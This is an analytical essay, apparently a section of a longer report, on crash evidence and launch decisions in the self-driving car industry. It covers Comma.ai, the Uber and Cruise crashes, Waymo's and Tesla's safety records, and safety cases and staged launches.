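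This is a proposal, not a description of what insurers charge. The paper's comparison of cities did no better than simpler methods at predicting the crash rate of a city left out of the data. The proposed method also had little data on how software updates change risk, because about 99% of the crashes involved one labelled version. It estimates how often crashes happen but not what they cost, and a single catastrophic injury could bankrupt a small company.

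### Comma.ai and the regulator's questions

In September 2016 George Hotz, who ran the startup Comma.ai, announced the Comma One, a $999 device that drivers could add to their own cars. Hotz said it wouldn't make a car self-driving but was equivalent to Tesla's Autopilot (Crowe, 2016, *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit*). It upgraded driver-assistance features that some Hondas already had. Hotz argued that it should be legal wherever Honda's own systems were (Eno Center for Transportation, *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation*).

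Ambition seems to have been the main pressure to move quickly. *Comma.ai drops self-driving device after warning from U.S. regulators* (Lienert and Somerville, 2016) reports that Hotz had printed T-shirts reading "We are gonna be so rich."

On 27 October NHTSA sent Hotz a letter with 15 questions, mostly about safety, including how to install the device and what Comma.ai had done to make sure it was safe. Electrek reported that the answers were due by 10 November, with penalties of up to $21,000 a day for failing to comply. NHTSA urged Hotz to delay sales "unless and until you can ensure it is safe", but did not forbid them, as The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016) pointed out. It also warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective, according to Fortune (2016). Hotz cancelled the product on 28 October and complained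 that the agency had opened with threats instead of a conversation.

Brad Ideas' *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* argued that the same treatment would have stopped Tesla's Autopilot from getting started. It also suggested that developers can't answer some questions about a system based purely on machine learning that they could answer about a more conventional one. Jalopnik's *The Feds Were Right To Question The Safety* called NHTSA's questions reasonable, which seems right. Two weeks is a short deadline for a tiny company, but anyone about to sell the device should already have known most of the answers. Because the Comma One was cancelled, nobody outside the company found out whether it was dangerous.

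Comma.ai survived, and about a month later it released its driving software, openpilot, for free. It went on to sell the hardware that runs openpilot, and buyers install the software themselves. Openpilot's notice describes it as research software and not a product, offers no warranty, and makes users responsible for obeying local law. These terms moved responsibility from the company to its customers but did not make pedestrians any safer.

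### Uber in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit was still testing with safety drivers when one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated both the software and the company in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber had some warning of what went wrong. Its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, but the engineers had not designed the software to account for this. Managers also knew that safety drivers used their phones. They checked the cameras inside the cars only occasionally, but over about ten months they caught 18 people breaking the phone ban.

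Uber's crash record was more reassuring. Its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. But the record, like any record of supervised driving, left out the crashes that safety drivers had prevented.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried a driver and a second person who took notes on a laptop. Uber then had the driver take the notes too. It told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made note-taking simpler. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The second person would probably have noticed if the driver was watching television, though their job hadn't been to watch the driver.

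On the night of the crash the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The pedestrian was walking across the road, pushing a bicycle.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | The car kept its speed |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | The car kept its speed |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | The car kept its speed |
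| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving, then travelling along the next lane | The car kept its speed |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software detected an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software planned to slow down gradually |
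| 0.02 | | The safety driver took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions. It couldn't determine that she was crossing the road, even though the sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber relied on the safety driver in an emergency.

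The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software controlled the car. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and there was no rule for which system's braking commands took priority. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber and Volvo got the two systems to work together, which Uber could have done before testing at 45 mph at night.

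The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of safety drivers, and listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight as further factors. Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 staff but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

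Uber stopped all its road tests the next day. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing a week later, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May. The company returned to public roads in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The crash alone didn't end the programme. In April 2019 Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. In December 2020, after the pandemic had hurt its main business, Uber said it would hand the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invest $400 million in Aurora. Because of the crash, the programme lost nine months of road testing and its Arizona base, but it is unclear how much the crash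 contributed to the sale.

### Cruise in San Francisco

Of the three, only Cruise had launched a driverless service, offering rides in San Francisco from September 2021. By October 2023 its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, according to a law firm's investigation that Cruise (2024) published. That was far too short a distance to show how likely the cars were to kill a pedestrian.

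The investigation quotes GM's annual report for 2022, which set Cruise the goal of delivering its services "as soon as possible" but called safety "the gating metric". Cruise had permits in Phoenix and was exploring Austin, Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

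The software had misread the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after one instead of staying put. Cruise said a mapping error also contributed, because the car failed to recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable, but the dragging was clearly the software's fault. A careful human driver who had just run somebody over would probably have stayed still. A company could drive many millions of miles without meeting this situation, but it could test in simulation or with a dummy what its car does after hitting a person.

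An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew before Cruise briefed NHTSA and California's DMV a few hours later. At those meetings, staff tried to play a video of it, but the internet connection was poor and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day but didn't send it to the DMV for another ten days. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. Journalists saw a shorter video that ended before the dragging.

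The law firm attributed this to poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on showing that the Nissan had caused the crash. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, but Cruise and GM had hired the firm, and it did not interview the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The charge concerned the written report, while the law firm had concentrated on the meetings.

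### The cost of the crash and the cost of the concealment

The crash would have caused some of Cruise's losses even if the company had been completely open about it, but others came only from what the company left out.

| Loss | Main cause |
| --- | --- |
| Settlement with the pedestrian, which press reports put at $8 million to $12 million | Crash |
| Recall of the software in 950 cars | Crash |
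| $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA | Concealment |
| $500,000 criminal fine | Concealment |
| $112,500 fine from California's utilities commission | Concealment |
| Suspension of the driverless permit in California | Both |
| Halt to driverless service in every city, and layoffs of 24% of staff | Both |
| GM's decision to stop funding the taxis | Unclear |

The civil penalty comes from a consent order with NHTSA, under which Cruise also corrected four crash reports. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports the utilities commission's fine.

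The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of this size. Losing the permit did far more damage, but the loss is harder to attribute to a single cause. The DMV suspended the permit on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. It complained that it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and that the omission made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. But California's regulators also considered the cars a danger to the public (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*).

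Uber's experience suggests that Cruise might have had to stop for a while even if it had been honest. Uber gave investigators detailed data, and Arizona still suspended its tests. Uber's crash was worse, though, because the pedestrian died and no other car was involved. If Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting, the DMV might have settled for a temporary pause while Cruise fixed the software. Nobody can know, but telling the DMV would have done Cruise almost no harm.

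GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, 14 months after the crash. It cited competition and the time and money needed to expand, and did not mention the crash. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year, so all three penalties together came to less than one day's expected savings. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) put GM's investment since 2016 at more than $10 billion. Silicon UK puts the investment at $2.4 billion and describes the $10 billion as operating losses, so the two figures probably count different things. Cruise was very expensive either way, and GM might have given up on it even without the crash. The crash and concealment probably made GM's exit more likely, because Cruise spent much of the following year off the road while competitors expanded.

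### Companies that ran out of money first

Comma.ai, Uber and Cruise are well known partly because something went wrong in public. A company that tests patiently until its money runs out doesn't prompt a federal investigation, and few people study it. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in October 2022 without opening a driverless service to the public, and smaller companies can close with even less notice.

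Studying only famous disasters may make early launches look worse for business than they are. Suppose ten startups launch early and ten wait. Of those that launch early, two close after a terrible crash and three run out of money. Of those that wait, seven run out of money. Launching early is better for the companies, since five survive instead of three. But somebody who studied only the famous disasters would find two early launches and no company that waited.

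Three cases therefore can't show how often early launches fail or whether waiting is better for a startup, but they are better evidence of how companies fail. Neither Uber nor Cruise needed a statistical estimate of how often its cars would kill someone to find the faults that caused the harm. Uber could have kept a second person in each car, though it would have had to pay some extra wages and run a smaller test fleet. Uber took at most nine months to make the Volvo's emergency braking work alongside its own system. Before carrying its first passenger, Cruise could have tested what its cars did when a person was trapped underneath.

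## What Waymo's and Tesla's driverless miles show

Waymo built a system to drive without a human and opened it one city at a time. Tesla sold driver assistance to car owners for years, then put a modified version of the software into driverless taxis. Waymo's cars have driven far enough to show that they injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, at least on city streets, but Tesla's record is still too short to show much.

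### Waymo's expansion

In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. Waymo (2026) reported that by March 2026 its cars were covering more than 4 million driverless miles a week. A software recall that year covered 3,871 vehicles, a rough guide to the size of the fleet and about 39 times as many cars as the hypothetical startup has.

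Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer injury crashes of any severity. That works out to three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 183 injury crashes where they would have had about 1,024. Allowing for chance in a count as small as three, the reduction in serious crashes is between 85% and 99%.

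The record also isn't getting worse as the service grows. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the previous update, which ran through March 2026 and found 45 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. That implies three serious crashes in total, the same number the later update implies. Waymo's cars therefore apparently had none in the next 51 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about ten.

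Passengers' safety doesn't seem to come at the expense of people outside the car. Waymo's cars were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against 93 predicted by the benchmark, and 9 with cyclists, against 65. The weakest result is for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against a predicted 169. These make up nearly half of the cars' remaining injury crashes. The totals don't separate crashes where the Waymo hit the car in front from those where another driver hit the Waymo, so they can't show whether unexpected braking is part of the problem.

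### How far to trust the comparison

The doctors who campaigned for driverless cars relied on a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Waymo uses the same method for its current figures. It compares all the crashes it has to report to NHTSA with a local human benchmark. The benchmark is corrected for unreported injuries and weighted towards the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also sorts the crashes by type, so that readers can see a bad result for pedestrians, for example, even if the total is good.

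Peer reviewers assess whether a method is sound. Waymo also publishes its list of crashes and its mileage by small area, so the reviewers or anyone else can repeat its calculation, but they have to trust Waymo's figures for how far its cars drove.

Without the allowance for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such allowance, so it may make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

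Empty seats can't explain most of the improvement. Driverless cars are often empty and so have fewer people to injure, but Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside. The rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed was also 82% below the benchmark.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own study, by Teoh and colleagues, of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over that distance. They were in 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

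The two analyses agree much less about individual cities.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Its injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | IIHS: all police-reportable crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% fewer |
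| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% more |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | not covered |

Waymo's injury rate varies little from city to city, but the human benchmark varies by a factor of more than three, so the benchmark largely determines how large the reduction looks. San Francisco has the best result by Waymo's measure and the second worst by the institute's.

The institute counted many crashes without injuries, and Waymo's cars may avoid injuries better than they avoid minor damage. Police may also record fewer minor collisions in San Francisco than elsewhere, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. Austin's result is based on few crashes. I trust the agreement about injuries more than either set of single-city figures.

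Waymo's comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. It also counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car. If a motorcyclist swerved around a stopped taxi and hit a wall, the crash would appear in neither Waymo's count nor the human benchmark.

### Why deaths remain unsettled

At the 2024 national rate, human drivers would cause about 2.6 deaths over 220 million miles and 3.2 over 271 million. The zero-failure formula gives a fleet as dangerous as human drivers a 7% chance of covering the shorter distance without a death and a 4% chance of covering the longer one. Even a record without a death would only just have reached 95% confidence by June 2026, and one death would have brought it back below that level.

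The national rate is probably too low a benchmark, because it includes freeways and counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. At the 2022 surface-street benchmark rates, human-driven cars covering Waymo's miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles would have been in about seven fatal crashes. This estimate is approximate because Waymo's Bay Area service extends beyond San Francisco.

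Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too low. But its serious-injury category includes deaths, and at most three of the crashes in that category could have been fatal, leaving aside any fatal crashes for which Waymo couldn't obtain a police report. Human drivers would have done as well about 8% of the time if all three were fatal, and less than 0.1% of the time if none were. Whether the evidence on deaths is already convincing therefore depends on two or three crashes and on the choice of benchmark.

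Waymo's researchers also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, putting the company's software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers usually have. But simulating human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

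Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. They don't drink or text, and if they prevent at least 85% of serious injuries, their remaining crashes would have to be unusually deadly to cause as many deaths. But a company that required statistical proof of fewer deaths would still be waiting for it after 271 million miles.

### The freeway problem

All of Waymo's comparisons are limited to surface streets because, the company says, it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. Its 95% figure is therefore not direct evidence of how safely its cars drive at 65 mph.

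Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones, and recalled 3,871 vehicles to correct the software. It resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

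California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, for both testing and rides. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the agency called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had kept entering work zones despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections. Before the ban can end, Waymo must show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order doesn't apply. It still provides more than half a million passenger trips a week on surface streets.

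Waymo says the incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a crash rate. A defender of Waymo could add that human drivers also drive into roadworks by mistake, and that nobody has published a comparison. The ban also has a drawback, because it sends passengers onto surface streets, where human drivers have 2.3 times the fatal crash rate they have on freeways.

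Even so, the DMV's decision seems right. Construction workers stand a few feet from fast traffic, and they get nothing from the experiment. More importantly, Waymo had told the public it had fixed this fault, but it came back within about three and a half months. When a company's fix fails, its next assurance should count for less until somebody has tested it.

Waymo had the best evidence in the industry when it opened freeway rides, but well over 100 million miles on surface streets had not prepared its cars for a closed freeway lane. That is worrying for a startup, which would have much less evidence when entering a new operating domain.

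### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with 10 to 12 Model Y cars and a safety monitor in each. It started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Musk predicted that the service would reach half the US population by the end of 2025. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that by July 2026 it had reached only a handful of other cities in Texas and Florida, often in outlying areas.

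Tesla told investors on a call in July that customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in its robotaxis. Only 380,000 of those miles were without a monitor in the car. Tesla's head of AI said the unsupervised miles had produced "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

With no events in 380,000 miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is

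3.0 / 0.38 million = 7.9 per million miles

A fleet with almost eight notable incidents per million miles could therefore have produced this record. "Notable" has no standard meaning, but if it means a crash with an injury, that rate is about 4.5 times the national human benchmark of 1.76 per million miles on surface streets. An average human driver would have about an even chance of covering 380,000 miles without such a crash. The claim is therefore compatible with both excellent and quite dangerous cars.

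"Zero notable incidents" could still include minor crashes. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter openly critical of Tesla, counted three driverless crashes a month in NHTSA's records from May to July. At least six had happened by the end of June, though all of them may have been trivial.

Tesla's driver-assistance record should be counted separately from its robotaxi record. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes deaths that don't count towards the robotaxi total, and neither do the billions of miles that Tesla's customers have supervised.

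### A car without a steering wheel

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Federal standards generally require all three. Tesla did not announce an exemption, and it certified that the Cybercab complied with every applicable standard.

NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. According to its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards did not apply. The Chinese-language report *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) says the agency sent Tesla 21 requests and extended the deadline for answers to 30 October.

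The inquiry concerns the vehicle's design, so even a favourable result would not show that the software drives well. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* that in Europe the car would have needed approval before it carried passengers.

NHTSA is also considering a September petition to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries. Three videos can't show how often the robotaxis speed, but Tesla could quickly check its own speed records.

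### The newest crash reports

Motorhead counted 24 driverless crashes over nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, including nine in August and six in September. Robotaxis with a safety monitor on board had 19 more, two of which injured somebody. Driverless mileage was growing quickly, so a rise in the monthly count doesn't by itself mean the cars were getting worse.

Tesla's driverless cars had about 12 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range of roughly 8 to 18. Under the same federal reporting rules, Waymo's rate across four cities was 5.6, about half Tesla's. Waymo's rate in Austin is a fairer comparison because Tesla started there. That rate was 10.2, which is not clearly different from Tesla's.

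These numbers don't establish the newsletter's headline claim that the robotaxis have become less safe than humans. The institute judged only 22% of earlier driverless crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, its cars would have about 2.6 such crashes per million miles, compared with a national benchmark of 4.1 for human drivers on surface streets. Tesla's real share is probably higher, because in 2025 federal rules stopped requiring companies to report many trivial incidents. Nobody can tell whether Tesla's rate is above or below the benchmark without reading the individual reports.

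Injuries would be a better measure, but there are hardly any. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that sent someone to hospital. If that was the only injury crash in 2 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 2.4 per million miles, which is above the national benchmark and below the one Waymo uses for Austin. Waymo's benchmark reflects the districts where Waymo drives, though, and Tesla may have chosen easier ones.

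The Cybercab had eight recorded crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and four involved cars with a human supervisor in several cities. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the driverless crashes all happened at about 5 mph or less. The two accounts disagree about injuries. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that put somebody in hospital, while Webtekno says both injury crashes happened during faster test drives with a human on board.

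Five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes happened while a remote employee was driving the car. In four of them, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox contain no such case, according to Motorhead. Crash reports leave out remote takeovers that ended safely, so Loynds's observation that every takeover in the reports ended in a collision doesn't show how often takeovers fail. The number that ended safely would be much more useful, but only Tesla has it.

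On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes that the company didn't make clear whether this includes supervised driving, so the total can't be reliably used to calculate a driverless crash rate. A crowd-sourced tracker put the fleet at more than 1,300 cars.

Musk told investors, in a call that AllMind transcribed, that Tesla wants to expand as fast as possible "without harm to anyone". He said the fleet's total miles were growing by more than 10% a week. At that pace, the total doubles about every seven weeks. Public crash reports lag by about that long, so outsiders can judge the fleet on only about half the miles it has driven.

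### What a good record says about the first launch

Waymo, too, launched before it had confident evidence about deaths. By its 2020 launch it had driven at least 10 million autonomous miles, many of them presumably with a safety driver, and even 20 million driverless miles would have been far too few to measure a death rate. The company had to rely on simulation, supervised driving and its internal release rules. Its later results don't show that it was right to launch in 2020, because nobody had them then.

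Suppose a startup thinks its cars have a 60% chance of causing half as much harm as human drivers and a 40% chance of causing twice as much, so that launching raises expected harm by 10%. It launches anyway, and over 2 million miles its cars are in one injury crash, where human drivers would have been in about 3.5. The startup can now be about 99% sure that its cars are safer than human drivers. Launching was still a bad bet given what it knew at the time, and a company that made the same bet with the worse cars would probably have hurt more people than human drivers would have.

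The startup could reply that it had no other way to find out, and that the worse cars would have added only about 3.5 injury crashes before it noticed. That is a serious defence if it had exhausted its other tests and would have stopped. Waymo's data suggest that finding out needn't take long if the system is very good. If Waymo's cars had been as safe in 2020 as they are in Phoenix now, about 4 million driverless miles would have given it an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that they were in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The hypothetical startup could drive that far in ten months.

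The same standard applies to Tesla. When it began removing its safety monitors in January 2026, it had fewer than 2.5 million paid robotaxi miles, nearly all of them supervised, and a vast record of driving with driver assistance. Tesla could not tell from either how often the cars would crash without supervision. It may have had convincing evidence from internal tests, but a good safety record in 2027 would not prove that it had such evidence in January 2026.

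A company's safety record after launch is better evidence of its judgement when it has made many similar decisions. Waymo has approved driverless service in several cities, and in all five for which it publishes results, its cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That would be hard to achieve by luck, so it is a good reason to trust Waymo's judgement about another city with similar streets, but not about freeways, where it has approved public rides twice and withdrawn them both times.

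## Launching in stages, with power to stop

A company that can't prove its cars are safe can start with a few cars on easy streets, expand only when the evidence supports it, and decide before the first ride what will make it pull back. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar view from a panel of engineers. Since nobody can prove perfect performance, the panel wanted confidence to come from several layers of evidence and clearly defined operating limits.

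The main attraction of launching in stages is that a mistake does less harm. On US surface streets, human-driven cars are in about 1.76 injury crashes per million miles. If the hypothetical startup runs 100 cars for a year and they turn out to be five times as dangerous, they will be in about 35 more injury crashes than human drivers would have been. If it finds this out by running 20 cars for six months, the figure is 3.5. Far fewer people live where those 20 cars drive, though they still bear a risk they didn't choose.

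### From claim to evidence

Even before a small launch, a startup needs a reason to think its cars are safe enough for it. A safety case sets out that reason as a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence for the argument. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller claims until they can test each one.

Suppose the startup wants to run 20 cars in one district, in daylight and dry weather, at no more than 25 mph. Its main claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk under those conditions. Part of the case might look like this.

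| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cars stay within their operating domain | The software refuses other destinations and parks the car if it starts to rain | Records of attempts to send cars outside the domain |
| A car can stop for a pedestrian ahead | It detects pedestrians 100 feet away and needs about 48 feet to stop | Track tests with dummies, and detection distances from supervised driving |
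| A computer failure doesn't leave the car moving | A separate computer brings it to a stop | Tests in which engineers disconnect the main computer |
| Stuck cars get help quickly | The remote staff can handle calls from every car at once | A drill with all 20 cars |

Low speed makes the pedestrian claim easier to support. If a car takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 48 feet to stop from 25 mph and 128 feet from 45 mph. Sensors that reliably detect pedestrians at 100 feet would therefore support the claim at 25 mph but not at 45 mph.

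A good reviewer looks for situations where the argument fails. For example, a child might step out between parked cars 30 feet ahead, where the sensors' range doesn't help. The company would then have to avoid such streets or limit its cars to about 18 mph beside parked cars. A child could still step out closer than 30 feet, so the safety case should state the remaining risk.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW approved the first system it sold that drives the car while the human looks away. BMW limited the system to motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). A taxi company can't start with conditions that simple, because its passengers want to travel from door to door.

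### Waymo's release guidelines

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company approves driverless software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, lists 12 criteria. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it applies them before it releases safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or changes vehicles.

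Some of the criteria concern how the cars drive. Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start, and compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and watching the danger. It also predicts the fleet's crash rate at each level of severity and compares it with a human benchmark. Other criteria cover traffic law, pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they shouldn't. Several concern the engineers' work, such as whether they have analysed the hazards, tested every requirement and investigated each bug assuming its worst plausible outcome.

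Approval passes through three levels. An expert responsible for each method reports on the new release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board also sets limits on the launch, including how many miles the fleet may drive, in total and in each city, and how quickly the new software spreads through it. Staff monitor the cars afterwards and can suspend all or part of the service. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but single events have blocked releases and restricted services.

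The guidelines contain no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues want the industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure. Waymo sets its own targets before each review, which makes them harder to lower after a bad result, but outsiders can't tell how demanding they are. A startup could truthfully say it follows Waymo's method if it adopted all 12 criteria but set easy targets for each.

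Waymo checks its earlier predictions against crash data from after a launch. This check would be more convincing if the company published its predictions before entering a new city, so that others could compare them with what happened. Even a thorough process can lead to a wrong approval, since Waymo presumably used this one before opening the freeway rides that California has now banned.

### Aurora's trucks and the observer

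Aurora began hauling freight in driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. FleetOwner reported that Aurora had first "closed" its safety case, meaning it judged the evidence sufficient, and briefed federal and Texas agencies. The case covered nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests.

Less than three weeks after the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for this because the trucks contained some prototype parts. Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote in a company statement, *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, that Aurora was confident the trucks didn't need the observer, who would not operate them. According to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025), the observer could intervene if necessary.

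PACCAR's request doesn't prove that Aurora's safety case was wrong, since the manufacturer may have been worried about liability or its reputation. But a self-driving truck depends on its steering and brakes as well as its software, and the company that knew those parts best wasn't comfortable with an empty driver's seat. Aurora should have resolved this with PACCAR before it closed the safety case. The 6,000 driverless miles it had completed by then were far too few to settle the matter.

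In July 2026 Aurora introduced trucks from another manufacturer, International, with nobody behind the wheel. Its system had completed nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). An observer was probably in the driver's seat for most of those miles. Outsiders can't judge what the miles show without knowing whether the observers ever took over.

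Aurora also accepted the commercial cost of a narrow operating domain. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that weather limits restricted its driverless trucks in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. The company extended the domain to rain, fog and strong wind after more testing. A startup with little money would find it hard to leave its vehicles idle that often.

### Who can challenge the company's case

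The people who write Waymo's safety case do not run the tests it relies on, and another employee reviews the case for bias. This is much better than letting engineers judge their own work, but everyone involved works for Waymo. A startup with 30 employees could hardly achieve even that much separation.

Aurora had an outside firm, Edge Case, review its safety case. Aurora says the firm confirmed that the case was "well-structured", in line with good industry practice and actively maintained. A well-structured case can still rest on a false claim. It would help more to know which claims the reviewers tried to refute and whether Aurora let them see all the data they asked for.

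A regulator has more power to demand answers. California's DMV evaluates safety cases itself and may consult outside experts. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a company must describe how its evidence supports the case but doesn't have to submit all of the evidence, which can be technical and very long. This is practical, but a mistake in the underlying data could go unnoticed. The DMV can request more information, so it could pick one important claim in each application and ask for all the evidence behind it.

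Insurers and business partners can also refuse to go ahead. PACCAR got a person back into Aurora's trucks without a court order or an investigation. A startup that builds its own cars and insures itself has no such partner, so it has a greater need for an outside reviewer with the power to delay a launch.

### A stopping rule for 100 cars

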